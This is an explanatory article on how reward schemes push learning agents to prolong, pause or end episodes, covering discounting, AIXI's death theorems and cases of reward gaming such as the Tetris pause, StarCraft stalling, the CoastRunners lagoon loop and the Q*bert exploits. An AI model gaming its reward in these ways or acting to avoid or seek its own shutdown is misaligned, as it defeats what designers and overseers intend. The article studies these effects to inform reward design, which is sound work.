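# How reward gives AI agents reasons to prolong, pause or end an episode

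## How the end of an episode enters an agent's objective

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error, using a numerical score it receives after each action. Engineers use it to train game-playing programs and robot controllers and, in recent years, to improve language models, the programs behind chatbots. Training is usually divided into separate runs, such as one game of chess, one attempt at a maze, or one answer to a question. In many tasks, the program's own actions help determine when a run ends. For example, a chess program can resign, a robot can fall over, and a language model can stop writing.

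An agent can sometimes collect more reward by prolonging an episode, pausing it or ending it early. Researchers have recorded all three. A program that played Tetris paused the game for good when it was about to lose, and a simulated racing boat circled for points instead of finishing its race. Such behavior can follow from how reward is calculated, particularly the value given to time after the episode ends, even when the learning method has no fault.

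### Reward, return and discounting

The agent is the learning program, and its environment is everything it acts on. At each time step, the agent observes the state of the environment and picks an action, and the environment returns a new state and a reward, which is a single number that can be positive, negative or zero. The agent picks actions by a rule called its policy. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network, and training adjusts the network so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. An episode is one run of the agent from start to end, after which the environment resets and a new episode begins.

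Training does not aim at the next reward alone. It aims at the return, the sum of the rewards from a given step to the end of the episode, and most algorithms count later rewards for less than earlier ones. If n steps remain and they pay r₁, r₂ and so on up to rₙ, the return is

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ

Here γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. With γ = 0.99, a reward that arrives 100 steps late is multiplied by about 0.37. With γ = 1, rewards are not discounted and the return is their sum. The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from there, and an optimal policy maximizes the expected return.

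Discounting also keeps the sums finite. In a task that never ends, a reward of 1 at every step would add up to infinity without discounting. With γ below 1, a reward of r at every step adds up to r/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, the total is 100 times a single reward.

### What an ended episode is worth

Once an episode has ended, no more reward arrives. Theorists often model this by having the interaction continue in an absorbing state, which leads only to itself and gives zero reward at every step. The return is unchanged because adding zeros doesn't change a sum. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues, 2025) describes language models this way. A model writes its answer in tokens (words or pieces of words), and when it writes the special token that closes the answer, it enters an absorbing state with zero reward for the rest of the time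 available.

With this device, the value of ending an episode is the reward for the last step plus zero for everything after it. An agent that maximizes return continues when continuing has a higher value than ending, and stops when it has a lower one.

Suppose that γ = 0.99, every step gives a reward of −0.1, and the task has no natural end. At any step the agent can instead exit, which gives a reward of −5 and ends the episode. Continuing forever has a discounted return of −0.1/0.01 = −10, while exiting immediately has a return of −5 because all later rewards are zero. Waiting k steps before exiting has a return of −10 + 5γᵏ, which falls as k grows, so an optimal agent exits immediately.

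If we add 0.2 to every reward during the episode, the optimal agent never leaves. Each ordinary step now gives +0.1, so continuing forever is worth +10, while exiting is worth −4.8. The same actions still lead to the same states, and each reward during the episode has risen by the same amount, but the reward after the exit is still zero. If the finished episode also gave 0.2 per step forever, exiting would be worth −4.8 + 19.8 = 15 against 10 for staying, and it would keep its original lead of 5.

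The agent's choice can change while the reward for each step is still negative. In this example, a bonus of about 0.05 a step makes staying and leaving equally good, even though the agent still loses nearly 0.05 on every step. If the agent loses enough reward by leaving, it can be optimal to stay and lose a little on every step forever.

In *Extending Differential Temporal Difference Methods for Episodic Problems*, De Asis, Elsayed and He (2026) point out that subtracting a large enough constant from every reward makes it optimal to end the episode as fast as possible, while adding a large enough constant makes it optimal to avoid the end. This happens because adding a constant c to every reward changes the return by c(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, or by cn without discounting, and the number of steps left, n, depends on what the agent does. They address this because some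 algorithms subtract the average reward from every reward to learn faster, which is harmless in tasks that never end but can change the optimal policy in tasks that do.

Their remedy shifts the terminal state's value of zero along with all the other values. The algorithm subtracts b from each ordinary reward, but on the step that ends the episode it subtracts b/(1 − γ). This is the discounted sum of subtracting b on that step and on every later step in an endless absorbing state. In the example b is −0.2, so the exit step gains 20 instead of 0.2, and the exit is again worth 15. De Asis and He, with Elsayed, prove that this correction preserves the ranking of policies. Undiscounted tasks need a variant because 1 − γ is zero.

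Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the ranking of policies if the agent has no influence on episode length. For example, if every episode lasts exactly 100 steps, adding 0.2 to each reward raises every policy's return by about 12.7 with γ = 0.99, and by 20 without discounting. The constant matters only where one policy's episodes last longer than another's. Designers often use this effect deliberately. A maze task, for instance, typically gives a reward of −1 for each step so that the agent learns to leave quickly.

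### Death in the theory of ideal agents

In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) proved a theoretical form of the same effect for AIXI and its relatives. AIXI is Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal reinforcement learner. It considers every hypothesis about its environment that a computer program could express, gives simpler ones more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected return. No real computer could run it, but theorists use it to study what a perfect reward maximizer would do.

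AIXI's probabilities for what it will observe next can add up to less than 1, because some of the programs among its hypotheses stop producing output at some point and no general procedure can identify them all in advance. Martin and colleagues interpret the missing probability as the agent's estimate of the chance that it is about to die. They define an agent as dead when it receives no further observation or reward and so takes no further action. This definition does not involve pain, loss or a built-in fear of dying.

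They then prove that, for an agent that maximizes return, death in this sense is equivalent to entering a state that gives zero reward forever. An agent whose probabilities sum to less than 1 therefore behaves as if death gave zero reward, even though its design doesn't specify that value.

Two theorems follow for a version of the agent that already knows how its environment works. If all rewards are non-negative, it avoids any action that brings certain, immediate death. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available. Both proofs assume that the agent always has some action whose value is not zero. Death has a value of 0, so the agent avoids it when the alternatives are worth more than 0 and chooses it when they are worth less. If rewards run from −1 to 0, adding 1 to each of them therefore turns a suicidal agent into a self-preserving one. Martin and colleagues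 call this result surprising because in the standard theory, where probabilities do add up to 1, no positive linear transformation of the rewards, such as adding a constant, changes an agent's choices.

The result depends on death having a reward of zero. A designer who writes an explicit death-state into the agent's model can give it any reward, and the agent's behavior will follow that choice. The theorems also cover only cases where death is certain. When the risk is smaller, the sign of the reward doesn't always determine whether the agent avoids death. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives a small example. A safe action gives a reward of 1, while a risky action gives a reward of 2 but has a 50% chance of killing the agent before the reward arrives. If each step of delay halves the value of a reward, always playing safe is worth 1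 and always taking the risk is worth 2/3. If both rewards are reduced by 0.6, playing safe is worth 0.4 and taking the risk is worth about 0.47, so the risky policy is now the better of the two even though every reward is still positive.

Wyeth and Hutter also doubt that the missing probability in AIXI represents death. They know of no strong argument that it tends to match a real chance of dying, and they think it is just as natural to treat it as ignorance of what comes next. This is a serious objection to the 2016 paper as an account of AIXI. It weakens the paper's lesson for ordinary reinforcement learning much less, because there the environment does end the episode and the return after the end is zero by definition.

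AIXI also differs from ordinary learners in living only once. An agent in episodic training may "die" thousands of times, and the learning algorithm adjusts its policy after each death. Martin and colleagues show that when AIXI does not know its environment, each risk it survives makes it more confident that the environment is safe, because only its own death could show otherwise. Over time, its estimate of the danger on the path it actually follows shrinks to zero, whatever the true danger is.

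Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest that negative rewards could serve as a safety device, because an agent built to seek its own end would shut itself down once it became competent enough to do so. They concede that a suicidal agent would itself be dangerous, and they warn that agents people can actually build may behave differently from these ideal ones.

### Termination and truncation

A game of chess ends because someone has won or the position is drawn, while a simulated walking robot may stop after 1,000 steps only because the researchers need the computer for the next run. Gymnasium, a widely used open-source library that connects learning algorithms to simulated environments, distinguishes these cases. The paper that describes it, *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski et al., 2024), defines termination as an end that depends on the state the agent has reached, typically success or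 failure at the task. It defines truncation as an end that depends on time, paraphrased as "The episode could keep going, but we ran out of time". To truncate an episode, the library counts steps and stops at a number the user sets. OpenAI Gym, the earlier library on which Gymnasium builds, did not clearly separate the two.

The label determines what value the learning algorithm uses for the time after the episode ends. The value is 0 after a termination, while after a truncation it is the algorithm's own estimate of what the final state would have been worth had the episode continued.

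Towers and colleagues give the example of a race over a set number of laps. If the finish counts as a termination, the agent should plan for only those laps. It can cross the line at a speed and angle that would put it into the wall a moment later, because the episode ends before the crash. If the finish counts as a truncation, training pushes the agent to drive as though the race continued, so it takes the last corner more carefully and loses some reward within the set laps.

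By definition, termination and truncation give the agent different objectives, and in the exit example this changes the optimal action. Suppose γ = 0.99, each step gives a reward of −0.1, exiting gives −5, and a time limit stops the episode after 50 steps. If the time limit is a termination, waiting has a return of about −3.95, which is better than −5, so the optimal agent waits. If it is a truncation, the objective still includes the losses after step 50, so never exiting has a return of −10 and the optimal agent exits.

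### Reward schemes and the length of an episode

Whether an optimal agent prolongs or shortens an episode depends mostly on how it receives reward. The table covers five simple schemes separately, for an episode of n steps, though many real tasks mix them.

| Reward scheme | Return of an episode of n steps | What an optimal agent does about length |
|---|---|---|
| Pay of p for every step | pn, or p(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ) with discounting | Prolongs the episode as far as it can |
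| Cost of c for every step | −cn, or −c(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ) with discounting | Ends the episode as soon as it can, unless later rewards outweigh the cost of reaching them |
| Score s only at the end, no discounting | s | Ignores length, and takes extra steps only where they raise the expected score |
| Score s only at the end, with discounting | γⁿ⁻¹s | Hurries toward a positive score and puts off a negative one |
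| Average reward per step over unlimited time | 0 for every episode that ends | Goes on forever if that averages more than zero; otherwise ends, with no preference about when |

Language models provide recent examples of the first four schemes. In training, researchers commonly give a model a score of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Ayoub and colleagues note that, without discounting, the expected return is then the probability of success. According to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), nearly all training of language models sets γ = 1, so a correct answer receives the same return whether it takes a hundred tokens or ten thousand. Ayoub and colleagues observe that this kind of training can still lengthen answers. That is consistent with the table, since extra steps carry no penalty and raise the expected return wherever they make a correct answer even slightly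 more likely.

Discounting the final score breaks the tie in favor of speed. For γ close to 1, Ayoub and colleagues show that the discounted return is approximately

p × (1 − (1 − γ)(L − 1))

where p is the probability of success and L the average length of the successful runs. With γ near enough to 1, success comes first, and length decides only between policies that succeed equally often. Further from 1, the order breaks down. Their example compares policies that always succeed, in three or four steps, with a gamble that takes two steps and succeeds with probability p. Let p be 0.9, and let the reliable policy take three steps half the time and four steps the other half. At γ = 0.99 reliability wins, 0.98 to 0.89. At γ = 0.8 the gamble wins, 0.72 to 0.58, and the changeover comes at about 0.93. Something similar seems to happen in practice. When the experimenters in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought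 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) lowered the discount factor on the reward for correctness, their model jumped between approaches more often and quickly abandoned any that did not seem to lead straight to an answer.

If the final score is a penalty, the same discounting favors delay. A loss of 1 counts as −1 if it comes now, as about −0.37 if it comes 100 steps later, and as 0 if it never comes. This is useful in a task such as balancing a pole on a moving cart, where the designer wants the pole to stay up as long as possible and may give −1 when it falls and nothing otherwise. In a game that the agent is about to lose, discounting also gives it a reason to prolong the game.

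A penalty per step has a different weakness. If each token is penalized by 0.01 and a correct answer earns 1, giving up at once scores higher than any answer longer than 100 tokens, even one that is certain to be right. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that a model may break off its answer to limit the accumulated penalty, and proposes discounting instead. Discounting shrinks the reward for a late correct answer but never pushes it below zero, the reward for an immediate failure. Ayoub and colleagues treat a small penalty per step as equivalent to discounting. This is compatible with the warning, which is about penalties large enough to steer learning on problems whose answers differ widely in length. Rewarding length can cause the opposite problem. In the experiments of *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, models given enough training learned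 to exploit rewards for length, and a penalty on repetition reduced the problem.

The average-reward scheme, intended for tasks that never end, uses the limit of the total reward divided by the number of steps, as the number of steps grows without bound. If an episode does end, the limit includes the endless zero rewards afterward. De Asis and colleagues conclude that every policy that eventually terminates has an average reward of exactly zero, whether it scored 1 or 1,000 before the end, which makes the measure a poor guide to episodic tasks. Dividing an episode's total reward by its own number of steps gives a different quantity. If each of n steps gives a reward of 1 and the end gives a further 10, the total, n + 10, grows with every extra step, while the total per step, 1 + 10/n, is largest for the shortest possible episode.

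The behavior described above maximizes an objective. A trained agent can behave this way for more than one reason, so researchers disagree about what such agents seek. A reward-seeking agent represents reward and chooses actions to get it, while a policy merely shaped by reward repeats the kinds of action that earned reward in training and need not represent reward at all.

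## Avoiding a loss by pausing or stalling: Tetris and StarCraft II

*The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (Murphy, 2013) describes the program that paused Tetris. Murphy built it to play games for the Nintendo Entertainment System, a 1980s home console. The program was never trained on reward. It infers what counts as progress from a recording of a person playing a game for a minute or so, then searches for button presses that produce more progress. Murphy published the paper on 1 April 2013 at SIGBOVIK, a conference for humorous computer science papers, and added a disclaimer that the work was real.

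### How the program inferred progress

The console has 2,048 bytes of working memory, where games store information such as the player's score, position and remaining lives in fixed places. Murphy assumed that some of these values always go up when the player is winning. The program reads only this memory, not the picture or sound.

A single byte is often a poor measure of progress. In Super Mario Bros., level 1-4 leads to level 2-1, so the second number falls although the player has advanced. The program therefore compares several bytes in lexicographic order, the way a dictionary orders words. It moves on to the second byte on a list only if the first is unchanged, so 2-1 comes after 1-4.

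The program builds each list one byte at a time. A byte qualifies if, with it added, the list as a whole never goes down during the recording, and if the byte itself goes up at least once while all the earlier bytes stay the same. The program adds one of the qualifying bytes at random and repeats until no byte qualifies.

Different random choices give different lists, so the program makes about a hundred of them. It draws 50 from the whole recording, three from each tenth of it, and the rest from frames spaced far apart. It weights each list by how much higher the list's value is at the end of the recording than at the start. The program then counts a change in the game as progress to the extent that heavily weighted lists go up.

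This procedure can't distinguish bytes that track the player's progress from bytes that rise whatever the player does, such as frame counters and the game's place in its background music. Murphy found that some of the lists the program learned from Tetris rose smoothly through the entire recording and looked like frame counters. Others jumped whenever a piece landed, probably because they included the score.

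### Why the program paused

The program chooses its moves by running the game in an emulator, software that imitates the console. The emulator can save the exact state of a game and return to it later, and the same buttons pressed from the same state always have the same result. The program can therefore try a move, see how it changes the game's memory, and rewind.

The program keeps 40 "futures", sequences of button presses built from ten-frame fragments of the human recording. Each lasts between 50 and 800 frames, or up to about 13 seconds. In each round, the program treats the first ten frames of each future as a candidate for its next move. It plays each candidate, then plays all 40 futures from the resulting point and compares memory at the end with memory at the start. It commits to the candidate with the largest gains, counting only the futures in which the objective went up. It then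 replaces the futures that did worst with new ones before the next round.

None of this is reinforcement learning in the usual sense, because reward does not adjust a policy. The closest thing to it is a rule that makes a fragment more likely to appear in new futures if it seemed to bring progress. During development, this rule sometimes made the program do nothing. The counters kept rising while the program waited, so the fragment "press no buttons" took over every future. Murphy capped the weights to prevent this.

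In Tetris the program completed no lines. Landing a piece earns a few points, so the search favored dropping pieces quickly over packing them well, and the stack grew to the top of the screen. Just before the piece that would have ended the game, the program pressed the start button, which pauses Tetris during play, and never unpaused it. Murphy described this with a line from the film *WarGames*, "the only winning move is not to play". The program could press start because the human recording included it, as players need the button to get through the opening menus.

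Murphy does not break down the scores behind this pause, but the method suggests an explanation. Near the end, every future in which pieces keep falling reaches the game-over screen within seconds, and the game then resets much of what the lists measure. Pausing preserves those values, and some counters probably continue to rise, which is how he explains similar pauses in another game, Bubble Bobble. Pausing therefore scores best. In each later round, resuming still leads to the fatal piece, so staying paused scores best for as long as the program runs.

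In Bubble Bobble, pausing helped the program. With one life left and monsters closing in, it paused for about a thousand frames while the search kept replacing its futures. When the search found a good one, the program resumed the game and killed three monsters. In Tetris, with the stack at the top, there was apparently no good future to find.

The program had no general tendency to avoid losing. In Super Mario Bros. it got through the difficult second level and then had Mario jump into the first pit of the third. Murphy believes the search scored this as the best future available, because dying set Mario back by only one screen and the number of lives was not part of the objective. This fits the explanation that the program paused Tetris because losing would have lowered its score.

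### Stalling for a tie in StarCraft II

The StarCraft II agents, by contrast, learned from reward. StarCraft II is a strategy game in which players mine resources, construct buildings and raise armies. A player wins by destroying all of the opponent's buildings. In *StarCraft II*, Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues (2017) presented a research version of the game, made by the AI company DeepMind with the game's publisher, Blizzard. As a first test, they trained agents against the weakest of the game's ten built-in opponents. An agent received +1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss, with no reward before the game ended. A game still undecided after 30 minutes counted as a tie.

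They tried three neural network designs and trained each one 100 times, with randomly chosen settings each time. Each run lasted 600 million steps, which is more than six years of continuous play at about three actions per second.

None of the agents learned to win a game. The most successful one avoided constant losses by flying its buildings out of attack range, a special ability of its faction, the Terrans. The opponent has to destroy every building to win, so it had difficulty finishing the game within 30 minutes. Vinyals and colleagues plot only the best settings for each design, so it is unclear how many of the other runs did the same.

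Other agents in the study were rewarded for changes in the game's running score, which counts resources, units and buildings. They were passive too, and most left their initial workers mining and built nothing further. A tie had no special value under this reward, but mining raised the score steadily without risk.

### What stalling is worth

Let p be the agent's chance of winning if it fights. Without discounting, a fight has an expected return of

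p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1

while a tie has a return of 0. Stalling is better whenever p is below one half. An agent that would win one game in ten expects −0.8 from fighting.

Even an unreliable stall can be better than fighting. If it secures a tie with probability q and otherwise ends in a loss, its expected return is −(1 − q), which is higher than the return from fighting whenever p, the chance of winning by fighting, is below q/2. A stall that works one time in five is the better choice for an agent that wins fewer than one game in ten.

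For the agents of Vinyals and colleagues, p was close to zero, so stalling was the best strategy they had learned, though probably far from the best possible under that reward. The built-in opponents follow fixed rules, which Vinyals and colleagues describe as narrow and easy to exploit, and a competent player would beat the weakest one nearly every time, receiving +1. But an agent that almost never wins almost never receives the +1, so training can't make the actions that lead to it more likely. Nearly all the differences in reward that these agents could learn from were between losing and tying.

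Because discounting shrinks a late penalty, an agent that is certain to lose can increase its return by delaying the loss, even without a time limit. With a discount factor of 0.99, a penalty of −1 that comes 500 steps later, after just under three minutes of play, counts as only about −0.007.

Discounting can also move the threshold far from one half. Suppose a victory takes 500 more steps than a defeat because the agent has to build an army first. The +1 for winning then shrinks by a factor of about 150 relative to the −1 for losing, so fighting beats a tie only if the chance of winning is above roughly 99.3%. By this measure, even an agent with good prospects could do better by flying its buildings into a corner to force a tie.

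### Freezing the clock and running it out

Both programs avoided a loss by keeping the game undecided. The Tetris program paused the game, so the fatal piece would never fall, while its search continued outside the game. The StarCraft agent could not pause, so its opponent kept attacking, and stalling worked only because the rules made an unfinished game a tie after 30 minutes.

Each time it chose an action, Murphy's program compared the consequences of pausing with those of playing on, using an objective written in its code. The StarCraft agent's network instead picked its actions directly from what it observed. It could have learned to stall without calculating anything about ties, because training would have strengthened whatever actions happened to come before a 0 instead of a −1.

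A fix for one problem can therefore fail for the other. Changing the value of a tie would not have affected the Tetris program, which never reached a result. Removing the start button would have stopped it from pausing, but Murphy was reluctant to ban a button by hand. He proposed letting the program skip a turn so that it could search for longer without pausing. This would work well in Bubble Bobble, but in Tetris unlimited skipping would have the same effect as pausing.

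Some Atari agents stall without a pause button or a place to hide. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) reports that agents learn to do nothing in Pitfall and not to serve in Tennis. Random play in these games brings far more negative reward than positive, so a score of 0 is better than anything the agent is likely to reach by trying. The researchers argue that agents learn to do nothing even when episodes are cut off after a fixed time. Inactivity still scores zero under a cut-off.

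### Scoring a tie as a loss

If a tie counted as −1, stalling would no longer give the StarCraft agent an advantage, at least without discounting. A successful stall would return −1, while a fight with win probability p would return 2p − 1 on average, so the agent should fight if it has any chance of winning. More generally, if a tie is worth d, fighting is better when p is above (1 + d)/2. If d is −0.5, for example, the agent should fight when its chance of winning is above 25%.

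With a discount factor of 0.99, the change would have almost no effect for most of the game. A 30-minute game has about 5,000 steps, so at the opening the penalty has a weight of about 10⁻²². It only becomes noticeable in the last few minutes, when an agent that has spent the game hiding has little left to attack with. The designer would also have to raise the discount factor, for example to 0.9999, where the penalty counts as −0.61 at the first step.

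*Agent Plasticity* (Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues, October 2026) used a rule of this kind in a chess experiment. Language models played against a weakened version of Stockfish, a strong chess program. Between rounds the models could revise their own notes and code, but their networks did not change. A win scored 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0. A game that reached 300 plies, or 150 moves by each side, counted as a loss.

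One of the models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, had written its own chess engine, a program that looks ahead to choose moves. After one of its games reached the limit and scored 0, the model changed the engine to value draws, which still scored half a point, more highly as the limit approached. In a later game, the engine held a draw until Stockfish made a mistake, and then won. Singh and colleagues present these two games as an example of a model carrying a fix forward, so the games don't show how often this happened. As in Tetris, the preference was part of an explicit objective that a search maximized, and it didn't come from reward training.

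### Adding a cost for delay

A small penalty per step also makes stalling less attractive, but the right size depends on the discount factor. Without discounting, a penalty of 0.0001 per step gives an agent that stalls to a tie over 5,000 steps a return of −0.5, so a moderately good agent should fight. At 0.0002, stalling returns −1, the same as an immediate loss. Above that, an agent that can't win does best to lose quickly instead of stalling.

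With a discount factor of 0.99, the per-step penalty has to be much larger to affect an agent facing certain defeat. Each step of delay shrinks the −1 penalty for losing by 0.01, so the agent does better by delaying as long as the per-step penalty is below 0.01. That threshold is fifty times the one at which an undiscounted agent would start to give up.

In *Learning Tennis Strategy Through Curriculum-Based Dueling Double Deep Q-Networks*, Mohan (2025) trained an agent to play a simulated tennis game, with a discount factor of 0.99. Full matches often ran for 800 to 1,500 steps, which slowed training, so he cut them off at 750. He added a small penalty for unfinished matches to discourage very long rallies, and named a winner by comparing sets, then games, then points, so stalling could no longer produce a neutral result.

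The trained agent won 98% to 100% of its matches but played very defensively. More than 60% of its rally shots were defensive lobs, compared with roughly 5% to 15% for professionals. Mohan attributes this to rewards and game dynamics that favor survival over attack. One reward encourages delay by giving the agent 0.05 for every shot that keeps a rally going. A player who only lobs would receive about 0.4 from this reward in an average rally, while the basic reward for winning the point is 1.

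A simpler reason to lob is that the simulator gives lobs a slightly better ratio of wins to losses. Before adjustments for fatigue and the opponent's skill, a lob wins the point outright 6% of the time and loses it 5% of the time, while an aggressive shot wins 16% and loses 15%. The agent therefore wins about 55% of the points that end on its lobs and about 52% of those that end on its aggressive shots. Lobbing would make sense even for an agent rewarded only for winning points, so the long rallies are weak evidence of stalling for reward.

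### Changing what the agent observes about the clock

Stalling can also keep an agent from winning. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes an agent for Stratego, a board game in which players hide the identity of their pieces. The agent often moved a piece back and forth between two squares to threaten a weaker one. As a result, it drew some games against people that it could have won.

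The researchers altered one of the agent's inputs after training rather than changing the reward. Stratego counts as drawn if nobody attacks for long enough, and the agent receives a number that shows how close the game is to that point. A setting called "eagerness" makes the draw seem nearer than it is by raising the remaining share of the time to a power, so a power of 2 would turn one half into one quarter. This relies on the trained policy responding to the clock, and it would do nothing for an agent without that input. The researchers also restricted repeated threats by the same piece.

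Designers sometimes want agents to hold out. Games of Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for territory, can reach a stalemate, and the agents in *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) had no way to agree on a draw. The researchers therefore ended games in draws at random, with a 5% chance each year after the first two years of game time. In a draw, each player's reward was its share of the supply centers, the territories that decide the game. A player with no realistic chance of winning could still gain by surviving and keeping its centers, but it could not plan for a fixed final date.

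## Looping to collect points: the CoastRunners boat race and its relatives

The Tetris and StarCraft programs kept a game going to avoid losing. An agent that is doing well can also have a reason to keep going, if it has found a way to collect reward repeatedly and finishing the task would stop it from doing so. The best-known example is the boat race game CoastRunners.

### The lagoon in CoastRunners

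CoastRunners is a video game in which boats race around a course. Most players try to finish quickly, ahead of the other boats. But the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, and doesn't directly reward progress around the course.

In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described an agent trained to play CoastRunners. OpenAI had included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games, assuming that the score would reflect how well a player raced. Instead of racing, the agent circled in an isolated lagoon and knocked over the same three targets, timing its movement to hit them just as they reappeared. Although it repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored 20 percent higher on average than human players, and higher than was possible by completing the course normally.

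Finishing is costly in such a game because it ends the chance to score. Let r be the points per second that the loop earns, T the number of seconds left, and F all the points an agent would collect by racing to the finish, including the targets on the way. Without discounting, looping until time runs out is better than racing straight to the finish when

r × T > F

OpenAI's post gives neither the length of a run nor the points available on the course, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose one circle takes 10 seconds and hits three targets worth 100 points each, or 30 points per second. Completing the course takes 60 seconds and yields 2,400 points. Looping earns more than this whenever more than 80 seconds remain, and in a run of 180 seconds it earns 5,400 points.

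In this example, racing earns 40 points per second, more than the loop does. Racing gives a lower total only because the agent earns nothing for the 120 seconds after the finish. If a new race began at once and the score carried over, the agent should keep racing, since three races would earn 7,200 points. With a single race, the best plan is to circle for 120 seconds and then race to the finish, which earns 6,000 points. An agent can time this only if it can tell how many seconds remain.

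Discounting limits what a loop can be worth. With a discount factor of 0.99 per second, 30 points per second is worth at most 3,000, even if the race never ends. The course is worth about 1,800 by the same measure, so a bonus of about 2,200 points for finishing would make the agent race. Without discounting or a time limit, no bonus would be large enough, because the agent could always do better by circling once more before collecting it.

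### A boat race of fixed length

The CoastRunners agent had two possible reasons to stay in the lagoon. The targets kept reappearing, and finishing would have stopped the scoring. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a small boat race in which only the first reason applies. A gridworld is a grid of cells in which an agent moves one cell at a time. In this one, the agent steers a boat around a track and receives +3 whenever it enters an arrow tile in the clockwise direction.

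Every episode of the boat race lasts 100 steps, so the agent can't gain by delaying the end. Each step also gives a reward of −1, but this adds up to −100 for every policy.

Leike and colleagues also judged the agent by a measure it never saw, the number of times the boat had gone around the track clockwise, minus any counterclockwise movement. The reward doesn't track this measure, because an agent can earn as much reward by stepping back and forth on a single arrow tile as by driving laps. Each pair of steps loses 2 points and gains 3, so an episode of 50 pairs earns 50 points.

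The team trained two standard learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each, using 20 different random seeds and discarding the worst quarter of the runs. Both algorithms learned to collect a high reward and moved back and forth instead of completing the race, so they did badly on the hidden measure.

The agents probably went back and forth because that is easier to learn than completing laps, which would have earned just as much reward. Going back and forth requires the right move on only two tiles, while a lap requires it on every tile of the track. Once an agent had found the shorter pattern, the reward gave it no reason to change. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a reward can fail to select the intended behavior, but it provides little evidence about whether the agents were seeking reward, because a reward-seeking agent would have had no preference between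 the two patterns.

Leike and colleagues acknowledge that the test can seem unfair, since the agent cannot know that dithering is a less valid way to earn reward. They reply that designers will often write imperfect rewards in the real world, and that they want agents to follow the spirit of an objective rather than its letter. Neither algorithm has any mechanism for doing this.

### The Q*bert exploits

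In the Atari game Q*bert, the player hops between platforms while enemies give chase. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, found two ways to collect points without advancing. They trained their networks with an evolution strategy, which doesn't assign credit to individual actions. In each round, it makes 798 randomly altered copies of a network, has each play one game, and combines the 50 highest-scoring copies into the next network. A loop spreads if the copies that perform it finish with more points.

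The researchers' set-up favored long loops. They did not discount the score, and they let each episode continue through all of the player's lives to allow strategies that span several lives. They stopped any game still running after 25,000 steps.

One network gathered some points at the start and then stopped trying to complete the level. It waited until an enemy was right beside it and jumped off the platform, and the enemy followed and died. The agent lost a life, but killing the enemy earned enough points for an extra life, and the agent kept repeating the cycle. The loop earned points and delayed the end of the game, which comes when the player runs out of lives. If the researchers had ended each episode at the first death, the loop would have ended with the first jump.

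Another network completed the first level and then jumped from platform to platform, apparently at random. Instead of advancing to the second level, the game made the platforms blink, and the score climbed to nearly 1 million before the time limit of 25,000 steps. Chrabaszcz and his co-authors did not know why the game did this. A higher limit would presumably have brought a higher score, if the bug lasted.

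The network's average score over 30 test games was much lower, at 263,242, with a standard deviation of 433,050. Chrabaszcz and colleagues explain that 22 of the 30 games ended with a low score. Eight games at about 970,000 points and 22 at about 6,000 would give almost exactly this average and standard deviation, and in that case no game's score was near the average. Two other training runs with the same method produced networks that averaged 16,673 and 5,137.

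The same network played all 30 games, which differed only in how they began, with the agent doing nothing for up to 30 steps. That was enough to make the network miss the bug in most games. Its behaviour looks more like a response to a particular sequence of events than a general strategy for reaching the bug. But nobody understands the bug, so even an agent trying to trigger it might not be able to do so reliably.

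### The bicycle that rode in circles

Designers sometimes create such loops when they try to help an agent learn. An untrained agent may never reach a reward that comes only at the end of a long task, so designers often add smaller rewards along the way, a practice called reward shaping.

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded it for riding toward the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters around its starting point. On each circle, it earned reward while heading toward the goal and lost nothing while heading away.

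In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) reduces the problem to a few positions leading to a goal. Each move loses 1 point, and the move into the goal earns 100. If the designer adds 3 for every move in the right direction, a move forward earns 2 and a move back loses 1, so each trip forward and back earns 1. Without discounting, the bicycle can always increase its return by making another trip before going to the goal.

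The remedy is to take back the bonus when the agent moves away. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, gave this a general form. The designer assigns every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is higher for states that seem closer to success. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the extra reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. In Klassen's example the potentials are 0, 3, 6 and 9 for successive positions. A move forward now earns a bonus of 3 and a move back a penalty of 3. A trip forward and back costs 2 in total, exactly as it did before the designer added anything.

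The same cancellation happens on any closed loop when there is no discounting. Each state's potential is added when the agent arrives and subtracted when it leaves. A bicycle that returns to its starting point therefore earns no extra reward, whatever route it takes and whatever potentials the designer has chosen.

Ng and colleagues proved that adding rewards of this form never changes which policies are optimal. They also proved that any other kind of added reward, apart from positive linear changes to the whole reward, can make an inferior policy optimal in some environment, unless the designer knows more about that environment. They traced several known bugs in reward shaping to rewards not based on a potential.

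### What discounting changes

With discounting, a loop can earn shaping reward at every step, and *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) corrects the common claim that cycles generate none. The guarantee is only that shaping adds the same total to every policy's return from a given starting state.

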